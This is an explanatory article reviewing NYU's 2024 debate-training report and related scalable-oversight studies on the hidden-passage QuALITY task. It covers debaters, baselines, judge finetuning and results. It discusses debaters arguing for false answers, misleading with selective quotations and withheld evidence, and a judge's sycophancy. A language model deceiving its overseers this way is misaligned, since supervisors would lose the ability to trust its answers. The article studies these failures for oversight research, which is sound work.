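# The NYU debate training update of 2024: methods, baselines and preliminary results

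## The question the report asked and the task it used

*NYU Debate Training Update: Methods, Baselines, Preliminary Results* is an interim report on an attempt to train language models to argue against each other in front of a judge that has less information than they do. Samuel Arnesen, Rein and Michael wrote it in the Alignment Research Group at New York University, and Arnesen posted it on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI safety. LessWrong's *Debate (AI safety technique)* page dates it to 6 July 2024. They wanted comments on their methods before they moved on to longer debates. A full paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, followed in September 2024.

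The work belongs to scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways for a weaker or less informed supervisor to check the work of a stronger system. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Michael gave the example of an AI system that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A supervisor who does not understand the science cannot tell a good report from a bad one, and so cannot give the system useful feedback. Developers commonly train AI assistants on human ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

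Debate is one proposed remedy. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described a zero-sum game in which two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, a debater that says something false makes it easy for its opponent to win, and training models to win debates should teach them to avoid claims that an equally capable opponent can refute. Irving and colleagues regarded whether the claim holds in any particular setting as a question for experiment.

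Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start, and does not have to compare everything there is to say about the two places, because the debate follows one line of argument to a point the judge can check.

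A result from complexity theory suggests how far this could go. Suppose the judge is a fast algorithm H that answers a question q with yes or no. Alone, H can settle only questions that are easy to compute. If a debater may supply an argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some argument passes the judge's check. If an opponent may then give any reply y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument passes the check whatever the reply. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play is a large assumption, and human judges are not algorithms, so Irving and colleagues offered the result only as an analogy.

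In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. In the experiments that led up to the interim report, one debater is assigned the correct answer to defend and the other an incorrect one, which makes it possible to count how often the debater with the correct answer wins.

Arnesen and colleagues asked whether a judge can answer accurately from the transcript of a debate, whether debate is still useful when the debaters are more sophisticated than the judge, and, if so, which features of debate make it useful. The last question is hard to answer because a judge who reads a debate sees more evidence than one who reads a single speech and can also compare two opposing cases. Either of these might help even if the contest between the debaters contributed nothing.

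### The hidden-passage task

An experiment on debate needs debaters who know more than the judge and questions whose answers the experimenter knows. Irving and colleagues, writing when AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". They tried this on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a neural network that acted as the judge. The judge could identify a digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the true answer won 88.9% of the time.

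The equivalent for text uses QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The debaters can read the story. The judge sees only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' speeches and any excerpts they quote. Later researchers copied the setup of Michael and colleagues, who used only questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story and that every reader got right without a time limit. They paired the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. Since the stories are fiction, general knowledge is little help, and in 91% of their debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could misrepresent what the story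 meant but could not pass off invented lines as quotations.

Arnesen and colleagues adopted this hidden-passage task. A reader had objected to it in the LessWrong discussion of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a study on the same task that Akbir Khan and colleagues released in February 2024. The task in effect assumes that the judge and debaters are equally clever and differ only in what they have read, but future supervisors may face systems that reason better than they do. A quotation can settle what happened in a story, but there may be none that settles a physics question for a judge who cannot follow the physics. The reader wanted to see debates on such questions judged by a weaker model, and the results compared with those of the same model working alone. Michael and colleagues had also acknowledged that it was unclear how their result would carry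 over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill.

Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, agreed that the task was narrow but defended it on practical grounds. The team had first tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Models weaker than GPT-4 made poor judges. With GPT-4 in both roles, the transcript mostly added noise when the judge could already answer the question, and when it could not, the debaters could not argue well either. Hiding the passage from the judge avoids this problem and lets the experimenter score every verdict against an answer that careful readers have agreed on but that the judge cannot look up.

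That is a good reason to begin with the task, but it does not justify conclusions about gaps in reasoning. Experiments on school mathematics problems, posted a month after the interim report, suggest that the distinction is real. In those experiments, debate did only slightly better than a single adviser, often failed to beat a judge working alone, and did not become more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

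### Why the trend matters

Following Khan and colleagues, the NYU team measured two quantities. Debater skill is how often a model wins against other models in a round-robin tournament. Judge accuracy is how often the judge favours the correct answer when a model debates a copy of itself.

Skill here means persuading the judge of whichever answer the model has to defend, true or false, so a model could rank higher by becoming a better liar. Accuracy comes from debates between equally skilled models, so that neither answer has the better advocate. If accuracy is plotted against skill, a rising line would mean that extra skill helps the correct answer more than the incorrect one. A flat line would mean that the improvements cancel out, and a falling line would mean that training models to win makes the judge's verdicts worse.

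The direction of the line matters more than any single accuracy figure because researchers intend debate for systems that do not exist yet. A judge who does well with today's debaters might do badly with more capable ones. The trend across models of different strengths is the nearest available evidence on this, though it is still an extrapolation. Michael and colleagues warned that there might be a dishonest strategy capable of defeating the judge that their human debaters had not found, and that finding out would take much stronger pressure to win. Training debaters to win is the obvious way to apply that pressure.

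### What earlier experiments had found

The first tests on QuALITY were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three supporting excerpts. They then gave 194 online workers, who served as judges, 90 seconds with the story. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the story, excerpts and arguments. Judges did best with the excerpts and without the arguments. One possible reason was that the two arguments were independent, so neither exposed the other's weaknesses.

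Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They added a round of counter-arguments, kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw no arguments chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time under the simpler of two payment schemes. Those who saw arguments chose it 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both studies, however, judges could look at the story themselves, so the arguments had less to add.

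Michael and colleagues removed the judge's access to the story entirely and let the judge decide when to end the debate. Their 19 participants included 12 members of the university's debate team. They also introduced a comparison called consultancy, in which one expert, with no opponent, argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. They meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings, where the judge has to deal alone with an expert who may be lying. Arnesen and colleagues renamed it single consultancy to distinguish it from two new baselines of their own.

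Judges reached 84% accuracy in human debates and 74% in human consultancies (p = 0.04). Dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 argued less well than the humans, so these results are weak evidence for the hoped-for pattern, in which better experts make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The evidence is weak because neither GPT-4 figure differed significantly from the human ones, and the team added the consultancy and GPT-4 conditions partway through collecting the data.

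Khan and colleagues properly tested how judges' accuracy changes with debater skill, using language models as debaters. They used several models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and strengthened them by generating several speeches and keeping the best, or by having a model criticise and revise its own speech. With debate, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, against 48% and 60% for judges who had no help. The unaided figures are a weak baseline, because a judge who has not read the story has almost nothing to go on, and a few relevant quotations might raise accuracy without any debate. The trend is more informative, as accuracy rose with debater skill in debate and fell with consultant skill in consultancy. However, it depended on a capable judge. Debate helped GPT-4-Turbo a great deal and Claude 2.1 slightly, but had no clear effect when GPT-3.5 was the judge. The study also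 involved no training, so it could not show how models behave once they are trained to win.

Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had already tried training debaters and described the results in an update of 28 November 2023. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one speech without seeing the other's, and a judge model chose between the two answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the debater according to the judge's preference. If the judge gave the two answers scores of *a* and *b* (the raw values that a model turns into probabilities), the reward was *a* − *b* for the first speech and *b* − *a* for the second. In another version, Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, on the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and tested it on 500 others.

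The debaters learned to win more often. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that saw no speeches stayed at about 67% despite training on the same questions. But those figures average over all the debaters, weak and strong, at each stage of the judge's training, so they show that the judge got better at reading debates, not that better debaters made it more accurate. Radhakrishnan found no strong effect of debater skill on judge accuracy, and thought the most likely explanation was the limited ability of current models.

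As of the first half of 2024, judge accuracy had risen with debater skill when the debaters were not trained to debate, but had not clearly risen when they were trained to win. Arnesen and colleagues returned to training debaters, using openly available models and keeping the judge fixed while the debaters improved.

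## How the debaters and the judge were built

The NYU team needed debaters of clearly different strengths to see how judge accuracy changes with debater skill. They varied the underlying model, the transcripts it learned from, the number of speeches it could choose from, and whether it was trained to win. In the interim report's experiments, each debater gave one speech without seeing its opponent's.

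### Four models and sixteen debaters

The team began with two publicly available models, Llama2-13B from Meta and the larger Mixtral-8x7B from the French company Mistral AI. They used a version of Llama2 that could take in 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for a whole story. They also quantized both models, storing each internal number in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This reduced precision somewhat but let every model fit on a single A100 graphics processor.

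Neither model could debate well at first. Both were so wordy that they often ran out of space before reaching their main argument, and their arguments were vague. Arnesen and colleagues thought that being asked to debate had made the models imitate high school debaters, even opening with "Good morning, judge". The models were also too friendly to the other side and had trouble citing evidence. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had shown similar faults in earlier experiments.

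To improve the speeches, the team finetuned the models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. They started with 102 transcripts from the human debates of Michael and colleagues. Their hardware could not handle retraining a whole model, so they used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Even so few transcripts made the speeches shorter, more combative and better supported by evidence, though the models also picked up the students' slang. The team then added GPT-4-Turbo debates from Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which brought the total to 969 transcripts and reduced the slang. Nearly nine in ten of these transcripts came from GPT-4-Turbo, so a model trained on the larger set mostly learned to imitate a stronger debater.

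| Model | Base model | Finetuning transcripts | Trained to win debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Human | Llama2-13B | 102 human debates | No |
| Mixtral-Human | Mixtral-8x7B | 102 human debates | No |
| Mixtral-Combined | Mixtral-8x7B | 969 human and GPT-4-Turbo debates | No |
| Mixtral-DPO | Mixtral-8x7B | 969 human and GPT-4-Turbo debates | Yes |

Each model differs from the one above it in a single respect, so comparing adjacent models shows the effect of that change. The team ran every model at four settings of best-of-N, a way of selecting speeches, for a total of sixteen debaters.

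All sixteen debaters met in a round-robin tournament. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the debater with the higher average judge confidence over the two rounds won. The larger model, the larger set of transcripts, the training to win and each increase in N all helped. Correcting for the easier side widened the gaps between debaters, which suggests that they reflect real differences in skill.

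### Choosing the best of several speeches

Best-of-N makes a debater stronger without changing the model. The model writes N speeches for its assigned answer, a scorer rates them, and the debater delivers the highest-rated one. The scorer in these experiments was GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge. Scoring is difficult because a debate judge reads two speeches, and the opponent's does not exist yet.

Earlier experiments used a placeholder for the missing opposing speech. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* paired each candidate speech with a stock sentence that merely asserted the other answer. Khan and colleagues used the line "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." Almost any argument looks good beside a line like that. In an example from Khan's paper, the scorer gave two candidate speeches log probabilities of about −0.0002 and −0.048, which correspond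 to 99.98% and 95% confidence that the debater was right, so the choice between them depended on a small difference.

The NYU team instead had the model write M speeches for the opposing side, with M set to 2 throughout. If N is 4, for example, the scorer reads 4 × 2 = 8 short debates, and the debater delivers the speech that does best against the two invented replies. These replies are used only to select the speech and do not appear in the transcript that the judge reads, because the real opponent writes its own speech.

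This should favour speeches that hold up against evidence. A speech that depends on a misleading quotation might easily beat a bare assertion but lose to a reply that quotes the next line of the story. Radhakrishnan had acknowledged that the dummy was a simplification and that generating arguments for both sides would be closer to the aim of debate training, but found that the dummy worked well in practice. The NYU method also needs more computation. The example takes six speeches and eight readings, compared with four of each for a dummy, and the invented opponent is only as good as the model that writes it.

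### Training a model to win

Mixtral-DPO is the only one of the four models that the team trained specifically to win debates. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* explains that they preferred it to conventional reinforcement learning because it is easier to set up and tune. DPO needs pairs of speeches defending the same answer to the same question, with a verdict on which is better. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the better speech relative to the worse one.

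DPO measures this change against the starting model. Suppose training doubles the probability of the better speech and halves that of the worse one, so the ratio between them quadruples. DPO takes the logarithm of that factor of four, multiplies it by a constant called β, and converts the result into a probability that the model prefers the better speech. With β at 0.5, this probability rises from one half before training to two thirds. DPO trains the model to raise this probability across the whole set of pairs.

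The constant β also limits how far the model drifts. The larger β is, the smaller the shift in behaviour needed to meet the objective. Without such a limit, a model trained to win the judge's approval could write degenerate text. Standard DPO uses only which of the two speeches was preferred, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. The team changed this for the 2024 paper.

Only four of the sixteen debaters were trained to win. The other twelve differ in their base model, their transcripts and N. A rising line across all sixteen would therefore mostly show that better debaters of any kind help the judge, and measuring the effect of training to win requires comparing Mixtral-DPO with Mixtral-Combined. Best-of-N adds some pressure to win, since it selects the speech scored as most convincing. But it can only pick from speeches that the model was already fairly likely to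 write, while training can make a rare strategy common.

### Why the judge needed training

The team chose GPT-4-Turbo because it was the best judge available. In informal tests, the weaker models GPT-3.5, Llama2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B did little better than guessing, and letting a judge reason in writing before its verdict did not help. GPT-4-Turbo still had faults that could distort the comparison between debate and consultancy.

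One problem was poor calibration. A well-calibrated judge that is 70% confident is right about 70% of the time. Two simple ways to get a confidence figure from a language model are to ask it for a percentage and to look up the probability it assigns to each debater's name as the next word. GPT-4-Turbo's percentages were only loosely related to how often it was right, and its name probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1. Khan and colleagues had also found it overconfident. Their judge sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet remained more than 98% confident.

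This matters because the experiment relies on the judge's confidence as well as its verdicts. Confidence determines who wins a tournament match and which of several speeches is best. A judge that is almost certain about everything gives little information about which of two speeches is stronger.

GPT-4-Turbo also tended to agree with whoever was addressing it, which researchers call sycophancy. This does little harm in debate, where the judge reads both sides, but a lot in single consultancy, where the judge reads only one side and that side is wrong half the time. According to the 2024 paper, the judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before finetuning. At that rate, even if it accepted every correct answer, it would also accept 44% of the incorrect ones, so its accuracy could not exceed 78%.

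The same arithmetic applies to the consultancy results of Khan and colleagues. Their GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which limits its accuracy to less than 60%. They reported 54% accuracy for model judges. Some of debate's large lead over consultancy in their study may therefore come from the judge's tendency to agree with the consultant. Removing that bias makes consultancy a stronger baseline.

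Finally, superficial wording that added no evidence could sway the judge and raise its error rate by 10 percentage points.

### Finetuning the judge

The team finetuned GPT-4-Turbo on equal numbers of human and GPT-4-Turbo debates, and formatted half of the examples as consultancies so that one judge could handle both formats. The equivalent training set for the 2024 paper contained 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts.

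The judge learned to reproduce the verdicts and confidence levels of the people who had judged the original debates, such as 72% confidence that Debater A had won. Radhakrishnan had instead trained a judge on the correct answers. Khan and colleagues had tried two ways of training GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from the human debates. It judged better after learning to give only the letter of the correct answer, and worse after learning to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

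Arnesen and colleagues also tried training the judge on correct answers, but training on human verdicts gave better calibration, probably because correct answers do not show how doubtful a case looked. Human verdicts are also more realistic, since a supervisor who needed debate would not have the correct answers.

The team estimated that about 10% of the human verdicts used to train the 2024 judge might be wrong. In the GPT-4-Turbo debates, people had also judged only after three rounds, while the model in training was shown just the first, so it was learning verdicts based partly on arguments it was not shown. The team defended this by pointing out that Khan's judges had been no more accurate after three rounds than after one.

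After training, the judge gave the winner's name and a percentage expressing its confidence. To the team's surprise, the percentage was still not the best guide to that confidence. The probability the judge assigned to the winner's name had clustered near 0 and 1 before training, but now matched its actual accuracy almost perfectly. Arnesen and colleagues suggested that learning to express doubt in the percentage had also made the model less certain about the name.

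Finetuning raised the judge's accuracy from 69% to 74% on self-play debates by all the models. The gain in calibration was more striking. The team measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average over all questions of the squared difference between the probability the judge gave to an answer and the outcome (1 if that answer was correct, 0 if it was not). Lower scores are better.

A judge that always answers 50% is off by 0.5 on every question and scores 0.5² = 0.25. A judge that gives 90% to one answer scores 0.1² = 0.01 if that answer is correct and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is incorrect. Compared with always answering 50%, one such error worsens the total score more than two such successes improve it.

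GPT-4-Turbo's Brier score improved from 0.29, which is worse than always answering 50%, to 0.17. The original judge was right 69% of the time, and its score was close to the 0.31 it would have scored if it had always been completely certain. If it had put 69% on each of its choices, it would have scored about 0.21 with the same verdicts. Better confidence alone could therefore have produced more than half of the improvement.

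The number of points lost to superficial wording fell from 10 to zero, and the judge no longer favoured the consultant. But the wording test covers only the weaknesses the team thought to look for, and a debater that trains against a judge may find others.

### A judge stronger than the debaters

In the hidden-passage task, the debaters' only advantage is having information the judge lacks, and in this experiment the judge was the more capable model. This probably makes debate look better than it should, because a weak debater defending a false answer is less likely to find an argument that fools a strong judge. Radhakrishnan had accepted a similar compromise for practical reasons.

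Arnesen and colleagues agreed that a weaker judge would be ideal, but said they had seen no evidence of one successfully overseeing stronger debaters. They argued that weak judges may fail because they lack some absolute level of ability, rather than because the debaters outmatch them. They cited Levy and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Mixtral-8x7B on certain question-answering tasks more than doubled when the text grew to 1,000 tokens, roughly the length of a debate transcript. A model that cannot follow a text that long will judge badly regardless of how strong the debaters are.

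In early trials by Khan and colleagues, Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from GPT-4 debates on general exam questions, and they suspected this was because of its limited ability to weigh arguments. Google DeepMind also had weaker models judge debates on exam questions and found no positive results for debate, which Michael has described as a little disappointing. The one early exception came from George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller, who reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 could supervise GPT-4-level debaters on multiple-choice knowledge questions. The 2024 paper called this preliminary evidence.

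The failures fit the reply and the objection equally well, because the judges were weak in absolute terms and also weaker than the debaters. Telling the two explanations apart requires a judge that is capable but still weaker than the debaters, which newer models make possible. In 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on the baselines once the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability. The successful pairs included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, on both code and logic problems. A later version of the paper reports that, with less capable models, full consultancy led to much more false agreement than debate did.

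These results support the reply, since a judge weaker than the debaters can evidently still benefit. But the gap between models such as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 is small, and harder questions may require a more capable judge.

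## What the one-turn experiments found

Arnesen and colleagues ranked sixteen debaters, held the judge fixed, and plotted judge accuracy against debater skill. Accuracy rose with skill. The relationship was noisy but statistically significant, and it agreed with what Khan and colleagues had found using debaters with no debate training.

Advocates of debate hope that judges become more accurate as debaters improve, but the increase here may have a simpler explanation than competition. A better model may write clearer speeches and choose better quotations, which would help the judge even if the model had never faced an opponent. To isolate the effect of competition, the team needed a comparison that was identical to debate except that the models did not compete.

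### Two new forms of consultancy

Single consultancy cannot serve as that comparison, because it also removes the second speech and the chance to compare two speeches. Arnesen and colleagues therefore added two formats that lie between single consultancy and debate.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores two opposed single consultancies separately, and the experimenters average the scores. Suppose answer A is correct. After reading the consultant for A, the judge gives A 80%. After reading the consultant for B, it gives B 70%, which leaves 30% for A. As single consultancies, the first verdict is right and the second is wrong. The average for A is 55%, so ensembled consultancy picks the correct answer.

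Averaging also cancels a judge's habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking. If that habit adds *b* points to whichever side is speaking, A's two scores become 80 + *b* and 30 − *b*, and the average is still 55. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* gives another reason to expect an improvement. A judge may be unsure about most speeches but very confident when overwhelming evidence supports a correct answer, and averaging lets the confident score outweigh the doubtful one.

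In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together. Suppose one consultant quotes a character who vows to leave a planet, and the other quotes a later scene in which he has settled there. Each quotation looks convincing alone, so a judge who scored the speeches separately might give each side 75%, which would average out to a tie. A judge who reads both can see that the later scene decides the question.

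| Format | What the judge reads | What training to win rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One speech | Convincing a judge who reads only that speech |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two opposed speeches, scored separately | Convincing a judge who reads only that speech |
| Double consultancy | Two opposed speeches, side by side | Convincing a judge who reads only that speech |
| One-turn debate | Two opposed speeches, side by side | Beating an opposing speech |

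Comparing ensembled consultancy with double consultancy measures how much the judge gains from reading both sides together. Arnesen and colleagues expected some benefit because Zheng and colleagues (2023) and Liusie and colleagues (2024) found evidence that language models judge better when they see two responses at once. Those earlier studies used questions on which the judge had no knowledge disadvantage.

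The difference between one-turn debate and double consultancy measures the value of training against an opponent. Neither side sees the other's speech before giving its own, so the judge reads the same kind of transcript in both settings and judges it in the same way, and an opponent can make a difference only during training. A debater that has to beat a rival speech might learn to answer the rival's best point in advance, while a consultant has no reason to mention it. In a longer debate, the difference would also include the value of replies.

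### Debate and double consultancy came out level

When the team pooled the results across all best-of-N settings, the judge was more accurate in debate than in ensembled consultancy (p < 0.01). Accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and double consultancy (p = 0.38), and it rose with skill in almost the same way in both, so the upward trend did not depend on training the models against each other.

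Two steps in the table separate ensembled consultancy from debate. The last step made no detectable difference, so most of debate's lead probably comes from the first, which lets the judge read the speeches together.

The p-value of 0.38 means that if debate and double consultancy were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 38% of the time. The result is compatible with no benefit from adversarial training and also with a small one, so it does not show that the two methods are equally good.

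The pooled comparison was also poorly suited to detecting such a benefit, because only the four debaters based on Mixtral-DPO had any training to win. For the other twelve, debate and double consultancy are nearly the same experiment. If adversarial training raised accuracy by four percentage points for the Mixtral-DPO debaters and did nothing for the rest, the pooled difference would be one point.

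When accuracy is around 75%, a simple comparison needs about 29,000 independent verdicts per format for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. Using the same questions in both formats would lower that number, but a small benefit could still easily go unnoticed. The team also compared the formats separately for each model. Most differences were not significant, though each comparison used only about a quarter of the data.

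The upward trend also warrants some caution. Its sixteen points come from only four models, each at four settings of N, so the trend depends heavily on the differences among those models.

Arnesen and colleagues were not surprised that debate and double consultancy performed equally well, since one-turn debates leave little room for interaction. They thought any benefit from debate training would appear only in longer debates or with more capable models. One-turn experiments with these models cannot test that prediction. But the result does count slightly against the idea that a debater will learn to answer an absent opponent in advance, because that benefit could have appeared in a single turn.

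Earlier results on longer debates were not encouraging. Khan and colleagues had run debates of up to six rounds. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after that. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated the speeches during best-of-N selection, it found the correct side more persuasive and the incorrect side less persuasive as the rounds went on.

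Khan's team also read every transcript where a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the debater arguing for the correct answer had picked poor quotations, often overlooking a line that would have settled the question. In 26%, it had not responded adequately to its opponent. Another turn may not help such debaters much, so the prediction is more plausible for more capable models than for longer debates. The 2024 paper later found that judges were no more accurate after two turns than after one.

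The comparison with double consultancy also affects how to read earlier results. Khan and colleagues mainly compared debate with single consultancy, so the lead they measured for debate includes whatever the judge gained from hearing both sides and comparing them. Arnesen and colleagues concluded more generally that an experiment without baselines like double consultancy can produce a positive result that is not evidence for debate in particular.

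### The disagreement over single consultancy

Arnesen and colleagues included single consultancy so that they could compare their results with Khan's. Both teams found it less accurate than debate. As consultants became more persuasive, judge accuracy fell sharply in Khan's experiments but stayed flat or rose slightly in the NYU experiments.

The falling line had been a large part of the case for debate. Arnesen and colleagues suspected that their results differed from Khan's because of the judge. Khan's judge tended to agree with the consultant, but theirs had lost that tendency in finetuning.

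A judge's tendency to agree with the consultant is worth taking seriously because it limits the judge's accuracy. A judge that agrees with the consultant a share *r* of the time, where *r* is more than one half, can be right at most 1.5 − *r* of the time.

Khan and colleagues measured a consultant's skill by how often the judge agreed with it, which is *r*. On their graph, the highest possible accuracy therefore falls by one point for every point of skill above 50%. They added a point at 100% skill and 50% accuracy when they drew the trend line. For the finetuned NYU judge, *r* was close to one half, where the highest possible accuracy is close to 100%, so accuracy could stay level or rise.

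Khan's team offered a different explanation. The models they used had already learned from human ratings to argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so selecting for persuasiveness might mainly help the incorrect side by letting it explore deceptive approaches. The team did find that incorrect consultants gained more from best-of-N than correct ones. But the judge's bias could also produce this pattern, because correct consultants have little to gain when the judge already accepts nearly every correct answer.

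Several other findings also suggest that the judge mattered:

- People did far better than the model judge with Khan's consultants, reaching 78% accuracy against 54%. In debate the gap was half as large, at 88% against 76%.
- The model judge's accuracy in consultancy rose with the number of rounds, while correct and incorrect consultants both became less persuasive. Khan and colleagues thought that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to agree.
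- In a comment on LessWrong, Valentine described an unpublished check in which GPT-4 judged the human transcripts of Michael and colleagues. Its verdicts matched those of the human judges much more often in debates than in consultancies.

Michael has since said that Khan's judge was "way too exploitable by consultancy". That is the NYU team's own view, however, and the two experiments differed in more than the judge. Khan's strongest consultants were versions of GPT-4-Turbo that gave three arguments of up to 300 words each and answered questions in between. The NYU consultants were weaker models that gave one speech, and they may not have been good enough at defending false answers to lower the judge's accuracy.

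Some evidence also suggests that stronger consultants can mislead judges who are not especially agreeable. Khan and colleagues found that weaker consultants, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, persuaded people much less than GPT-4-Turbo had. A direct test of the NYU explanation would pair a judge with the same strong consultants before and after the judge was finetuned. The 2024 paper did not run that exact test, but it used a finetuned judge and newly trained consultants and again found no fall in accuracy.

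The judge's bias is therefore probably a large part of the explanation, though perhaps not all of it. The NYU result shows that the sharp decline Khan and colleagues observed is not inevitable, but it does not show that consultancy is safe.

### How training changed the speeches

Accuracy alone cannot show whether debate training works for the reasons its advocates give. According to the theory, a model that expects an opponent should avoid claims the opponent could expose as false, while a consultant should be more willing to make false but plausible claims. Arnesen and colleagues looked for such differences by counting quotations, using GPT-4-Turbo to analyse the speeches, and reading all the transcripts.

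The most encouraging result was that models trained with DPO gave longer and more accurate quotations from the story. A program checked each quotation against the text, allowing small differences such as punctuation. Better quotations should help a judge who has no other access to the story. It is unclear whether having an opponent caused the improvement, since Khan and colleagues had found that stronger debaters used longer and more reliable quotations without any training to win.

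Better quotations could also explain why accuracy rose with skill in both debate and double consultancy. In one of Khan's tests, the judge did best when the models could give only quotations, worse when they could add arguments, and worst when they could give only arguments. If much of the useful information is in the quotations, a model that quotes better will help the judge whether or not it has trained against an opponent.

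The NYU team next tested whether the quotations supported the speaker's case. They removed everything else from each speech and asked GPT-4-Turbo which answer the quotations favoured. It identified the speaker's side only 59% to 72% of the time, depending on which model wrote the speech; guessing would give 50%. Mixtral-DPO's quotations were easier to classify than the others, but the team considered the difference too small to emphasise.

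This test measures how well a model finds support for its side. Half of the speeches defend an incorrect answer, and a quotation that makes an incorrect answer look right counts as a success. Finding such support helps the model win but only sometimes helps the judge, so a higher score would not necessarily be an improvement.

For a broader comparison, GPT-4-Turbo read speeches by two models on the same questions and proposed differences between the models. The team then tested whether it could use each difference to identify which model had written an unlabelled speech. Many of the differences worked, with 65% to 85% accuracy, but they mostly concerned style. Models finetuned on GPT-4-Turbo's debates had a more neutral tone than those finetuned only on human debates, and DPO made the consultant excessively formal. Neither difference is much evidence of whether a model helps the judge find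 the truth.

From their own reading, Arnesen and colleagues thought the judge rewarded some good habits, such as quoting faithfully and with full context. They found no clear sign that consultants made more easily falsified claims, which is one of the theory's strongest predictions. They were still looking for a good way to measure this and asked readers for suggestions.

The researchers may have been looking for the wrong kind of dishonesty. In the consultancies that Khan's human judges got wrong, withheld evidence was a bigger problem than false statements. In 74% of them, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of the consultant, which often quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that contradicted it. Every quotation in such a speech can be genuine, so a count of false claims would miss this strategy. A judge who hears only one side also cannot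 easily tell whether a consultant is hiding contrary evidence or has none. An opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage, but in double consultancy the other consultant may quote it too, because it supports the answer that consultant is defending.

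## What later debate training experiments found

In the full paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (September 2024), the NYU team kept the hidden-passage task and a finetuned GPT-4-Turbo judge but changed most other parts of the setup. The debaters were versions of Meta's Llama3-8B, a newer but much smaller model than Mixtral-8x7B. Each debate had two turns, so the debaters could read and reply to each other's opening speeches.

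The source of the debaters' skill also changed. Only four of the sixteen interim debaters had trained to win. This time the team compared checkpoints, copies of one model saved at successive points while it trained to win, so an upward trend across them would be evidence about that training.

### Training on self-generated debates

The team first finetuned Llama3-8B on 2,574 speeches from the human debates and from Khan's strongest GPT-4-Turbo debaters. The model then debated copies of itself, and the team used the judge's confidence to tell which speeches worked. The team used a method called branching rollouts to collect the pairs of speeches that DPO requires.

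One debater in each debate is the target. In the first turn, it writes two opening speeches and its opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the debate. In the second turn, the target writes two closing speeches for each version, which gives four complete transcripts. The judge scores all four. This produces three pairs of speeches to learn from, one opening pair and two closing pairs.

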